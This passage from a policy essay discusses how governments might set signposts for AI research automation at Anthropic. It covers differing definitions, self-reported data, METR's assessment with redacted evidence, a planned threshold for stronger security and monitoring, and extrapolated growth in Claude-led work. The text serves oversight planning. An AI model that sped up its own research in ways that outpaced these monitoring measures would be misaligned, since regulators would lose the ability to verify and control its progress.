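The middle definition is probably closest to what RAND meant, so the signpost has not been reached yet, at least at Anthropic. Planners who had not settled on a definition beforehand could now choose whichever one gave the answer they wanted.

These figures also come from one company reporting on itself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking several measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, and whether automation speeds up progress in AI capabilities more than safety work. Spending is harder to reinterpret than a scale of automation. A planner could also watch how fast AI is improving, since a company might automate most tasks and still be held up by the few that remain.

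Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has its own signpost for speed: it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, the company said it had not reached that point. METR's later estimate of the speed-up puts Anthropic close to it, but the estimate's range includes values above and below that point.

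METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. A signpost therefore needs a rule for unclear readings. For example, a government could start its review once the top of the estimated range crosses the threshold, even if the best guess is still below it.

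A signpost also has to come early enough to act on. The share of work at Anthropic that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. If it kept rising by the same amount each month, it would pass 50 percent around February 2027. Verification technology might take one or two years to develop, so a government that waited for the 50 percent signpost might not have it until 2028 or 2029. A signpost at 10 percent would have given more warning, but AI passed that level at Anthropic before September 2026, so work on verification should start now.
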